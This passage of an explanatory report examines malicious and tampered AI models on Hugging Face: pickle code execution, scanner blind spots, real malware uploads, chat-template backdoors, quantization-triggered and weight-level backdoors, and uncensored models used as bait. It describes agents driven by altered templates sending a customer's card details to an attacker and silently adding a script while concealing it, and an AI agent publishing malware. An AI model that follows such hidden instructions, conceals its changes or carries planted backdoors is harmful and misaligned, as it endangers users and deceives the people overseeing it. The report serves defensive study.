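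Nobody would need to compare every model, because a small share of the repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. Matching hashes would show that the files on the hub today are the ones that were there before the break-in. They would not reveal a file that someone swapped for two days and then restored, or one that the hub sent only to certain users. To look for either, investigators could check files that people downloaded between July 11 and July 13, or complete records of what the servers sent.

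Signatures would let users run a similar check on every download, without waiting for an investigation. If Alibaba signed Qwen3-8B with a key that Hugging Face never held, an intruder at the hub could replace the weights but could not sign the replacement as Alibaba. Signatures would also help with abandoned names, as long as the user's software accepted only the original company's key and not one from the account's current owner. The software would also have to refuse unsigned files, since otherwise an attacker could leave the signature out. For now, that would mean rejecting many honest builds by volunteers.

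### One hub for almost everything

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang. Software built on the company's download library also connects to the hub by default, as noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out. Google and Microsoft draw on the hub for their own catalogues, so their customers can receive a bad model from Hugging Face without visiting the site. A break-in or a long outage there could affect all of these users at once.

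Having most models in one place also makes attacks easier to find. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark, a security researcher's project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found the five malicious models that Düzgün reported on. It may have missed others, because a scan can only find the kinds of attack it looks for. Still, nobody could have run this search if the models had been scattered across thousands of separate websites.

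Removal is also faster when models are hosted on a single site. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available in Ollama's library on November 28. Each additional hub is another place where a harmful file can remain after other sites remove it, although it also gives people another place to download models when the main site is down.

Concentration therefore probably helps against fake uploads, because one company can remove them for everyone, but it makes a break-in at that company much more serious. The competition reviews of Nvidia's purchase are unlikely to address that risk. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the reviews to centre on Nvidia's promise of openness, and an open hub can still be broken into.

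Splitting up the hub would lose much of its benefit. It would be better to leave the models where they are, store their hashes and signatures on systems that Hugging Face doesn't run, and keep full copies of the most popular models at other organisations. An intruder who replaced a file on the hub would then also have to change those outside records to hide the switch from anyone who checked.

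## Can opening a downloaded model run hidden code, and do scanners catch it?

A model can come from the genuine account, match its published hash and still run harmful code as soon as a program opens it. The code is usually in a pickle file or in Python files that come with the model.

The danger is greatest for developers, researchers and companies that load models with Python. Home apps built on llama.cpp use GGUF files, and llama.cpp doesn't open pickle files or run Python code from a repository. But attackers can exploit the chat template in a GGUF file, as they did in the five malicious models covered in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

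### How a pickle file can run code

When Python opens a pickle file, it follows the instructions inside in order. Most create simple values, such as numbers and lists, and combine them. But one kind fetches a function by name from the Python libraries on the computer, and another calls that function with inputs stored in the file.

Legitimate models use these instructions too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose weights are in a separate file. The pickle file names the weights file and a function to read it. When someone opens the model, Python calls that function and uses the weights it returns to finish building the model. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command for it to run. Python calls it in the same way, before the user has asked the model anything.

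An update can't remove this ability without stopping many genuine models from loading. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. The format spread anyway because it is convenient and PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses it.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. The header of a safetensors file might describe a block of 16-bit numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and give the block's starting position in the file. The loading program calculates the block's size as 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 34 megabytes, and copies that much into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need a bug in the loading program to run code.

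Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9 percent of them. The repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the counts don't show which file people used. But repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

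GGUF repositories have multiplied since then, so pickle's share may be smaller now. Pickle is unlikely to disappear soon, because uploaders often leave the old file in place when they add a safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues expected pickle models to remain a risk for the next few years.

### Formats that only look like plain data

Some formats avoid pickle but still describe more than weights. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a Hugging Face tool for sharing simpler statistical models, both describe a model in JSON, a text format for data. The loading program uses this description to select which Python functions to call, so the file influences which code runs even though it contains no code itself.

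*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six flaws in these two tools, all since fixed by the maintainers. Each let an attacker run any code through a specially made file, because the tool didn't properly check the file's instructions. These were reported flaws, not attacks in the wild. Other flaws have followed, including another code-execution flaw in Hugging Face software that became public in June 2026.

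Keras has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block dangerous files. While discussing one flaw with researchers, Google's security team said it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and that "models are code". The Keras team still fixed the flaw.

Users may trust safe mode more than Google's security team does. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be running two nearly identical Keras scripts. With safe mode off, the average answer was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried about hidden code. With safe mode on, the average was 7.8, and eight people worried. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the difference is large.

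### Code the user agrees to run

Choosing safetensors protects against code in the weights file, but other files in the repository can still contain code. Some models have a new design that Hugging Face's Transformers library does not yet support, so their developers include Python files that tell the library how to run them. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, came with files like these.

The trust_remote_code setting allows such files to run, and the cryptocurrency-mining fakes relied on it. Once it is on, the code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, so it can read private files and connect to the internet. The setting applies to every Python file the model loads, including later versions unless the user pins a specific version.

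Custom code is uncommon on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories there, or 1.74 percent. On ModelScope, the share was 4.65 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text, so people looking for a chatbot may encounter it more often than the overall share suggests.

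Reading the code before agreeing to run it is good advice for a programmer with one short file, but it doesn't work for most other people or for anyone who handles many models. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code on five hubs and found that 67,009 could run while a model loads. They also tried four common model scanners on these repositories, and none reported a problem in the code that could run. That is weak evidence of safety, because those scanners mainly examine model files, not the Python code beside them.

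### Malicious models in the wild

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious PyTorch models that anyone could download from Hugging Face. Loading either one ran code that gave an outsider remote control of the computer, and the hub's pickle scanner had not flagged them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new technique than a finished attack.

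*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a clearer attack, a fake Qwen2 model uploaded on March 27, 2026. Judging by its description, the model should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the main file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It contained an instruction that gave the attacker remote control. The model had 108 downloads over three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing from the researchers. Nobody knows how many of the downloads led to an infected computer.

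Comparing the file's size with its description would have exposed the fake. The scanners missed it because the attacker had packaged the file in an unusual way. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that this kind of packaging could get past scanners, and had told several of the affected companies and projects. Ali and Case believe the fake Qwen2 model was the first documented use of the technique in a real attack.

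The AI agent that JFrog caught publishing malware in November 2026 gave its first fake model three ways to run the same kind of attack, which ThreatRoundup lists as custom Python files, two pickle files and a chat template. Default settings in current software would have stopped the pickle files and the chat template, because recent versions of PyTorch block calls to the functions that the pickle files named, and Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. Neither safeguard stops custom Python files once the user has agreed to trust them.

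The agent's second fake, which triggered no warning, had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine. Both fakes sent any passwords and access keys they found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup therefore advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Cases like these are rare compared with the number of models on the hub. Ali and Case checked 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600, but described only two as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model. The other was disguised as an add-on for an existing model, and it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. The remaining 39 also did things a model doesn't need to do, such as running commands, but some may have been tests by researchers or hobbyists.

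By August 19 the pair had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two they considered real-world malware. One of the two had 126 downloads when they detected it, within an hour of its upload. That is fast for an unknown model, so many of the downloads were probably automatic.

### What Hugging Face's scanners check

Hugging Face scans uploads with its own and other companies' tools. Digregorio and colleagues compared five model hubs in 2025 and found documented scanning for malicious models only on Hugging Face.

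| Scanner | What it checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | All uploads, for known malware of any kind | Not designed for attacks on model-loading software |
| PickleScan | Which functions a pickle file would call | Leaves users to judge functions it doesn't recognise |
| Protect AI | Model files, against a list of known threats | Misses threats that are not on the list |
| JFrog | Model files in several formats | Does not support every format on the hub |
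| VirusTotal, added in October 2025 | Files, using results from many antivirus products | Designed mainly for ordinary malware |

The site then shows one overall label, which is the most serious result from any scanner. This helps when only one scanner recognises an attack, but one scanner's mistake can also make a harmless model look dangerous.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the labels with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded seven malicious test files, most of them based on the flaws they had reported in Keras and Skops, and four harmless ones. Four of the malicious files got the label "Unsafe", two got "Safe", and one still had no final label when the test ended. Two of the four harmless files also got the label "Unsafe".

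Both malicious files that got the label "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Protect AI reported "No issue" and JFrog reported "not a model", and the hub combined these results into "Safe". The test covered only eleven files, so it can't give a reliable error rate, and the scanners may have improved since it was run in 2025. But a hub should label a file "Not checked" rather than "Safe" if none of its scanners can read it.

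These scanners' totals also need careful reading, because one model can have several issues. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to Hugging Face figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. It reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, an average of about seven per flagged model.

A model can count as suspicious because it uses a feature that an attacker could misuse, even if the model uses it harmlessly, so the 51,700 flagged models are not confirmed malware. Protect AI's scanner marked as suspicious both of the harmless Keras files that the hub labelled "Unsafe". If each model is a separate repository, Protect AI flagged about 3.7 percent of the repositories it scanned, whereas Ali and Case found malicious behaviour in about 0.04 percent of theirs. The two groups looked at different models at different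 times, but a gap this large suggests that most of the flagged models were not malicious.

### How much scanners miss

Scanners that look for known dangerous functions often miss new variations. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which common software can open a pickle file, and the scanners they tested missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89 percent of these.

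Those rates come from attacks that the researchers built to get past scanners. They show that a skilled attacker can find gaps, but not that scanners miss 89 percent of the malware on Hugging Face. An attacker can also run a scanner privately, change the file until no warning appears and then upload it.

Results are less extreme for malicious models found in the wild. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on the 41 they had found. Protect AI's ModelScan caught 29 percent, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56 percent, Fickling caught 80 percent, and ModelAudit caught 93 percent. Because they had found all 41 with their own tool, this comparison can't show what that tool missed.

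### Allowing only expected functions

A program that loads models can refuse every function that is not on an approved list, instead of searching for bad ones. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Its list is short, so it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4 percent had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse.

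When a safeguard stops genuine models from working, people turn it off. The makers of Flair, a library for analysing text, did this so that their own models would load. One of those models, which finds names of people and places in text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner flags parts of it as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to go through the model's instructions by hand and then read Flair's source code to find out that it was harmless.

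Their own tool, PickleBall, tries to work out automatically which functions a normal model from a given library needs, by analysing the library's source code. When someone opens a model from that library, PickleBall allows only those functions. A model made with Flair can therefore load without giving every other pickle file the same permissions.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. It blocked all 84 malicious models, loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones, and slowed loading by about 2.6 percent. An attacker might still do harm using only approved functions, but that is much harder than when they can call any function.

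The remaining problem is the 20 percent of harmless models that PickleBall refused to load. A company that uses a few well-known libraries could probably deal with these one at a time. A home user can't easily tell whether a refusal is a mistake, and may switch to a less strict loader.

### Watching what a model does

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, opens the model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. It separates the model's actions from the normal activity of the surrounding software, then compares those actions with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Reading a password file triggers an alarm only if the model then does something harmful, such as sending the contents to another computer.

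Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the PickleBall test set:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only expected functions | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Scans the file | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Scans the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Scans the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 |

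PickleScan scored 94 percent on this test set, compared with 56 percent on new models from the hub, probably because the test set is old. Its malicious files use well-known methods, and scanner makers have had time to add rules for them. A scanner's score on old malware is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch new malware.

Most of ModelShield's 37 misses were harmless. In 23 files, the hidden code ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four more files had code that didn't work, and one was in the malicious group by mistake. The other nine matter more. Five needed software that was missing from the test computer, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers installed that software. The last four worked only on Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux.

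Whether a file that only prints a harmless message should count as malicious is debatable. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested a similar tool, MOAT, on nearly the same files. It missed 21 of 80 malicious files under the original, broader definition, which includes harmless messages, but none of the 59 that could harm the computer. It had no false alarms under either definition. The broader definition seems more useful to users, since a model has no good reason to contain hidden code, even if today's version only prints a greeting.

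MOAT also did well on real models. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They left out another 10,815 files, mostly because the models needed extra software to run, and they watched the rest only while the models loaded. Nobody knows how many malicious files MOAT missed, because the researchers checked only those it flagged.

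Both tools can miss code that waits for a certain date, input or type of computer before doing anything. They also can't protect someone who follows instructions on a fake page, as victims of the fake Privacy Filter did when they ran its script.

### Why most warnings can be false alarms

A quarter of the files in the PickleBall test set are malicious, but on a real hub the share is tiny. A warning on a real hub is therefore more likely to be a false alarm, even if the scanner works equally well in both places.

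To show the effect with invented numbers, suppose a hub has 3 million repositories, 100 of them malicious. A scanner detects 99 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 29,999 | 2,969,901 | 2,999,900 |
| Total | 30,098 | 2,969,902 | 3,000,000 |

The scanner raises about 300 false alarms for every malicious repository it catches, so a flagged repository has only about a 0.3 percent chance of being malicious. Checking each flagged repository by hand for ten minutes would take about 5,000 hours. Better detection would hardly help, because the scanner misses only one malicious repository. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would help much more, but the scanner would still raise about three false alarms for every malicious repository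 it catches.

Ali and Case saw the same effect with real models. They ran the four existing scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. They checked these by hand and confirmed that eight were malicious. The other 557 were false alarms, about 70 for each malicious model. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

In the invented example, a flagged repository is still about 100 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, so it makes sense to avoid a flagged model when a good alternative exists, especially a safetensors version from the original developer. A warning is weaker grounds for accusing the uploader or counting the model as an attack.

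A hub could scan every model quickly and then run only the flagged ones in a tool like ModelShield. PickleScan typically takes less than a tenth of a second per model, while ModelShield takes about 12 seconds. One copy of ModelShield can handle about 4,856 models a day, so it would need 618 days to check all 3 million repositories in the example but only about six days for the 30,098 flagged ones. The second check would remove many false alarms, but it would not catch models that the first scan had missed, such as the fake Qwen2. To catch those, the hub would also have to run some unflagged models, perhaps starting with new uploads that are quickly becoming popular.

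## Can a repackaged build behave differently from the model it is named after?

A repackaged build without malware can still answer differently from the model it is named after, because whoever made it may have changed the chat template or the weights. An honest volunteer can also pass on a harmful change by compressing weights that someone else had already altered.

Some of these changes create a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. Attackers have used altered templates against the public, but the evidence about sabotaged weights comes from laboratories and demonstrations.

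| What is altered | Who could do it | Main evidence | What a checker can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Anyone who repackages the file | Laboratory tests, and attacks in the wild in November 2026 | The template's text, which a person can read |
| Weights that misbehave only once quantized | Whoever publishes the full-precision weights | Laboratory tests | The compressed model's answers |
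| Original weights | Anyone who trains or retrains the model | Laboratory tests and a public demonstration | The model's answers, if the tester happens to set off the backdoor |

### How a template can change the answers

A chat template marks which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the model. It can also contain conditions, and many templates use them to add tool instructions only when tools are available. An attacker can use a condition to add an instruction whenever the user's message contains certain words, known as the trigger. The chat window shows the user's message and the model's answer, but not the added instruction.

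The template can add text without running a program on the computer. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF model could run code through its template. The cause was a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, and its maintainers fixed it in 2024. That fix doesn't stop templates from adding text, which is their normal function.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such an attack works. The researchers altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, without changing the weights. They then tested each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger.

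One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Another was to include a web address chosen by the researchers. The address could appear in plain view, in encoded form, or in a part of the answer that a web page would not display.

| Average across models | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
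| Answers with the planted address, visible | 0% | about 90% |
| Answers with the planted address, hidden | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the planted address, encoded | 0% | 67% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average, so someone trying out an altered model would probably notice nothing. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him, one model gave the correct answer, the priesthood, with the original template but said medicine with the altered one.

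Switching to another runtime gave no protection. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on only three of the 18 models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the success rate differed from the llama.cpp result by less than five percent on average. This is to be expected, since all four programs apply the template before the text reaches the model.

The models that followed instructions best also tended to be the easiest to hijack, which makes sense because the attack relies on the model following an added instruction. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar laboratory attack that also adds an instruction through the template and needs no retraining.

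### When the model can act

An altered build can do more harm as an agent with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, than by giving wrong answers that the user checks. Fogel and colleagues gave a browsing agent an altered build of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the invented customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

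They also altered the template of a model used as a coding agent. When the developer used an ordinary phrase that served as the trigger, the agent added an external script to the web page it was building. It told the developer about its other changes but not about the script.

On a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 percent of triggered runs with one model and 69 percent with another, but only 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way Qwen3-8B reasons before acting, since it often focused on the user's task or ran out of room to reason. They did not find that it recognised the attack and refused.

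Common defences against hidden instructions did little, because they look for suspicious text in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads, and the template adds its text elsewhere. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a second set of tasks from 83 to 36 percent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

### Why nobody noticed the altered templates

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot of the page for one of these, an altered build of Microsoft's Phi-4, which showed no warning after the hub had finished its security scan. Hugging Face's scanners look for known malware and dangerous code, which don't include an English sentence in a template.

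The hub's pages could also mislead someone checking the template. In 2025, Fogel found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the smaller builds that most people download. Hugging Face said it would not change the display immediately but would consider the issue in future designs.

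A better check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one the original developer published. An added condition shows up as extra lines. This works well for one model, but a hub that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms, because companies and volunteers often edit templates for good reasons, such as fixing a bug or adding their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for the combination of features typical of a backdoor, though they expect skilled attackers to find ways around it.

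Users can also override the template in the file, since llama.cpp and Ollama both let them supply a different one (Local Model Watch, *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口*, 2026). Supplying the original developer's template removes the hidden instruction, but users have to know that the option exists and where to find a good template.

### The first attacks in the wild

In January 2026, template tampering still seemed confined to research. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face for the software company Splunk. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 different templates worth reading. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious and called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited".

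Malspark's scan of Hugging Face on November 26 covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. It examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün, the scan's author, traced the five malicious models to two accounts.

An account named timdedid had published three of them on November 21 and 22. They were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people who work in computer security. When a message contained a very common English phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the model was part of an agent with command-line access and followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has publicly established what it would have done.

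The other account, Mir2k, used a slower method. It uploaded two models on November 22 and 24, each with a Windows program attached after the weights. Runtimes read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignored the program and the models worked normally. At this stage the templates were clean.

On November 26, after people had begun downloading the models, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones instructed the model to start every answer with a command. If a user copied that command and ran it on Windows, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Mir2k changed the templates again about nine hours later, according to Faisal. The command in the second version searched more of the user's folders for the model file.

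The hidden program could steal passwords saved in browsers, record typing, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. It also targeted two popular cryptocurrency wallets. Antivirus products raised no alert on the files in Düzgün's tests. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). At about 4.5 bits per weight, a model with more than roughly 3.5 billion parameters exceeds that limit.

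Because of the delay, the files people received depended on when they downloaded the model. A download on November 24 included the hidden program but not the altered template that activated it, while a download three days later included both. Reviewing the template on the first day would not have protected a user who then let an app fetch the newest version. Pinning the reviewed version would have kept out the altered template, although the hidden program would still have been in the file.

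Mir2k may have been planning more. The account also set up twelve empty repositories on the day it was created, named after models that people expected companies to release, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone searching for one of those models on its release day could have found Mir2k's page among the results.

### Downloads, takedown and the copy on Ollama

The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan, 2,428 a day later and 2,807 by November 28. Local Model Watch reports that nearly all of the first day's increase came from Mir2k's two models.

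None of these figures is a count of victims. ThreatRoundup explains that opening the files did nothing by itself. Mir2k's attack needed a person to run the command, and timdedid's needed an agent with permission to run it. The number of people or agents that did so is unknown.

A copy of one of timdedid's models stayed in Ollama's library after Hugging Face disabled the originals. KIberblick found it still available on November 29, with 173 downloads. The hash that Ollama listed exactly matched the one in Düzgün's report, so KIberblick could tell it was the same malicious file. Disabling the originals also didn't affect files already on people's computers.

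If Hugging Face had published the hash of every file it disabled for malware, Ollama could have blocked exact copies automatically. An attacker could get around such a block by changing any part of the file, but nobody had done so in this case.

Developers could fix the attached-program problem in the file format. Safetensors loaders refuse files with extra data after the weights. GGUF loaders could apply the same rule, and a hub could reject such files on upload. That would have stopped Mir2k's method but not timdedid's, which used only the template. Models in other formats also come with templates, so the template problem isn't limited to GGUF.

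Düzgün also released a free tool that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, and can rebuild a GGUF file without them. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises people to read its code before using it, because it had been public for only two days.

### One in 45,000, and what the scan could miss

The scan found five malicious repositories out of 226,310, or about one in 45,000. That is reassuring for someone who downloads a few well-known builds, but the figure covers only one hub on one day and only the kinds of tampering the scan could detect.

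The scan read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file, which is how one person could cover 2.56 petabytes of models. It could find altered templates and programs attached at the end of a file, but it could not test how a model's weights behave, so a model with sabotaged weights and an ordinary template would have passed.

The Malspark scan may also have missed some templates. It examined about two and a half per GGUF repository, while Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, about ten per repository. The difference doesn't prove that the scan missed any, because some files are only parts of a larger model or have no template. But if it checked only some of the builds in each repository, it could have missed an altered template in one of the others.

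The rate also depends on what counts as malicious. Düzgün removed security tests and research samples by hand, which is sensible for counting attacks but requires guessing the uploader's intentions. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code through the kind of flaw fixed in 2024, and four secretly changed the model's output.

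The audit's website claims no false positives but also calls its results "review prompts, not verdicts". The clearest of its four examples has "test" in its name and may well be an experiment. Such experiments could explain much of the difference between 24 and five. A user who downloads one by accident may still get altered answers.

The GGUF rate also leaves out malware in other formats, such as the fake Qwen2 repositories Antipov described. A rate per repository is also a poor measure of a particular person's risk, because both attackers targeted people looking for one kind of model.

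### Models that change when someone compresses them

An attacker can also design weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) first showed this for the quantization methods most common in GGUF files. Earlier research had shown it only for simpler methods.

A quantized build can behave differently from the original model because quantization discards information. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2. Two models that differ at full precision, one harmless and the other not, can therefore become identical once quantized.

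Egashira and colleagues tested three models with nine GGUF compression types, which use roughly two to six bits per weight. They tried to make the compressed models write insecure code, insert chosen content into answers, or refuse harmless requests. They compared each compressed model with its full-precision version.

| Unwanted behaviour | Reported difference between compressed and full-precision versions |
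|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7 percentage points |
| Inserting chosen content | 85.0 percentage points |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1 percentage points |

A single set of full-precision weights could work against all nine types at once, so the attacker wouldn't have to guess which one a volunteer would choose. The full-precision model did about as well as the original on standard tests, or better, so a volunteer who tested it before converting it would have no reason to suspect anything.

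In this attack, the volunteers who convert the model are honest. The attacker publishes a full-precision model that looks useful, and volunteers convert it because people ask for smaller builds. Checking a volunteer's identity or reputation doesn't help, and neither does reading the template. Testing the full-precision model doesn't help much either, because the harmful behaviour appears only after conversion.

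The attack requires control over the full-precision weights. A volunteer's compressed copy of Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B could therefore contain this kind of backdoor only if Alibaba had planted it. The risk is more realistic when volunteers compress one of the many retrained versions that other individuals publish.

Egashira and colleagues warn that complexity alone does not protect a compression method. The most direct precaution is to test the build that people will run and compare its answers with those of the full-precision model on the same requests. This has a fair chance of exposing the behaviours in the study, because they appeared often and didn't need a secret phrase. The requests have to cover the right subjects, though, since history questions would not reveal insecure code.

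### Backdoors in the original weights

The oldest of these methods is to alter the weights. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise seemed normal. It uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's.

Researchers have since planted more elaborate backdoors by adding harmful examples to training data, editing weights directly or retraining a finished model. Such backdoors can be hard to remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic, showed that planted behaviour could survive the training developers normally use to make models safe.

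A backdoor like this is much harder to find than an altered template, which is text whose conditions a tester can read. The weights are billions of numbers, and no individual number shows what the model will do when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester can ask questions and look for strange answers, but that works only if one of the questions contains the trigger.

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary messages. These numbers are invented. The chance that a test with 10,000 randomly chosen messages includes it at least once is

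1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

A tester would need to send about 300,000 messages to have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger phrase, and would still have to notice the odd answer. A plausible factual error, like the one about Tesla's father, would be easy to overlook. If the attacker chose a phrase that people almost never type by accident, random testing would be practically useless.

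Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though much better evidence that it doesn't misbehave often. For a build described as a plain conversion of a known model, comparing its weights with the original's is more promising than asking it questions, because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger.

The well-documented attacks on Hugging Face used scripts, Python code, pickle files or chat templates, and none is a confirmed case of an attacker spreading backdoored weights. This doesn't show that such weights are rare, because the scans that uncovered malicious files were not designed to find backdoored weights.

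An attacker can alter a template with a few lines of text, whereas putting a backdoor in the weights usually requires retraining the model and checking that it still works well. A criminal who wants passwords can therefore get them more easily with a template or a script. Sabotaged weights make more sense for a patient attacker who wants to influence a model's answers or code and would gain most by going unnoticed.

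### Why uncensored models made good bait

Many builds openly advertise that they differ from the original model. An "uncensored" model has been changed to refuse fewer requests. "Abliterated" models are changed using a common method based on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and other researchers that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses. Removing that part makes the model refuse much less often.

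Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels like these in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The hub's rules ban models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for either. In October, Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. It left similar models online and did not explain the difference when Stokel-Walker asked.

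People disagree about whether a hub should host these models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks they attract criminals. Determined attackers could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a ready-made download saves them the work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the result is just a model that answers questions. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

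That argument is about what users might do with the model, but users also can't tell from the "uncensored" label whether the model might harm them. Someone who downloads an uncensored build has agreed only to fewer refusals, and an uploader who is honest about that change may not disclose hidden instructions or password-stealing code.

All five models in the November attacks had names or descriptions that advertised them as uncensored or abliterated. This was good bait because the original developer usually doesn't offer such a version, so visitors expect to get it from an unfamiliar account. The lack of an official link or verified badge, which would normally help expose a fake, therefore seems natural. Visitors also expect the model to behave differently from the original, so an odd answer may not make them suspicious.

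Mir2k strengthened the impression by starting one model's name with "Huihui", the name of an account that publishes many abliterated models. Someone familiar with that account could easily have taken the file for a routine conversion of its work. For timdedid, the label may have helped attract people who want an uncensored model for security work, and they are more likely than most to let it run commands.

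If there were still about 6,500 such models in November, five malicious ones would be roughly one in 1,300, compared with one in 45,000 for all GGUF repositories. This comparison is very rough because the 6,500 include models in other formats. Also, only two accounts carried out all five attacks, so a single new campaign could change the rate greatly.

Most uncensored models are probably what they claim to be. But the uploader has deliberately altered the weights to remove refusals, so a difference from the developer's version is no longer a warning sign. Comparing the two versions would not easily reveal whether the uploader changed anything else.

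## What happens when the app itself is the fake?

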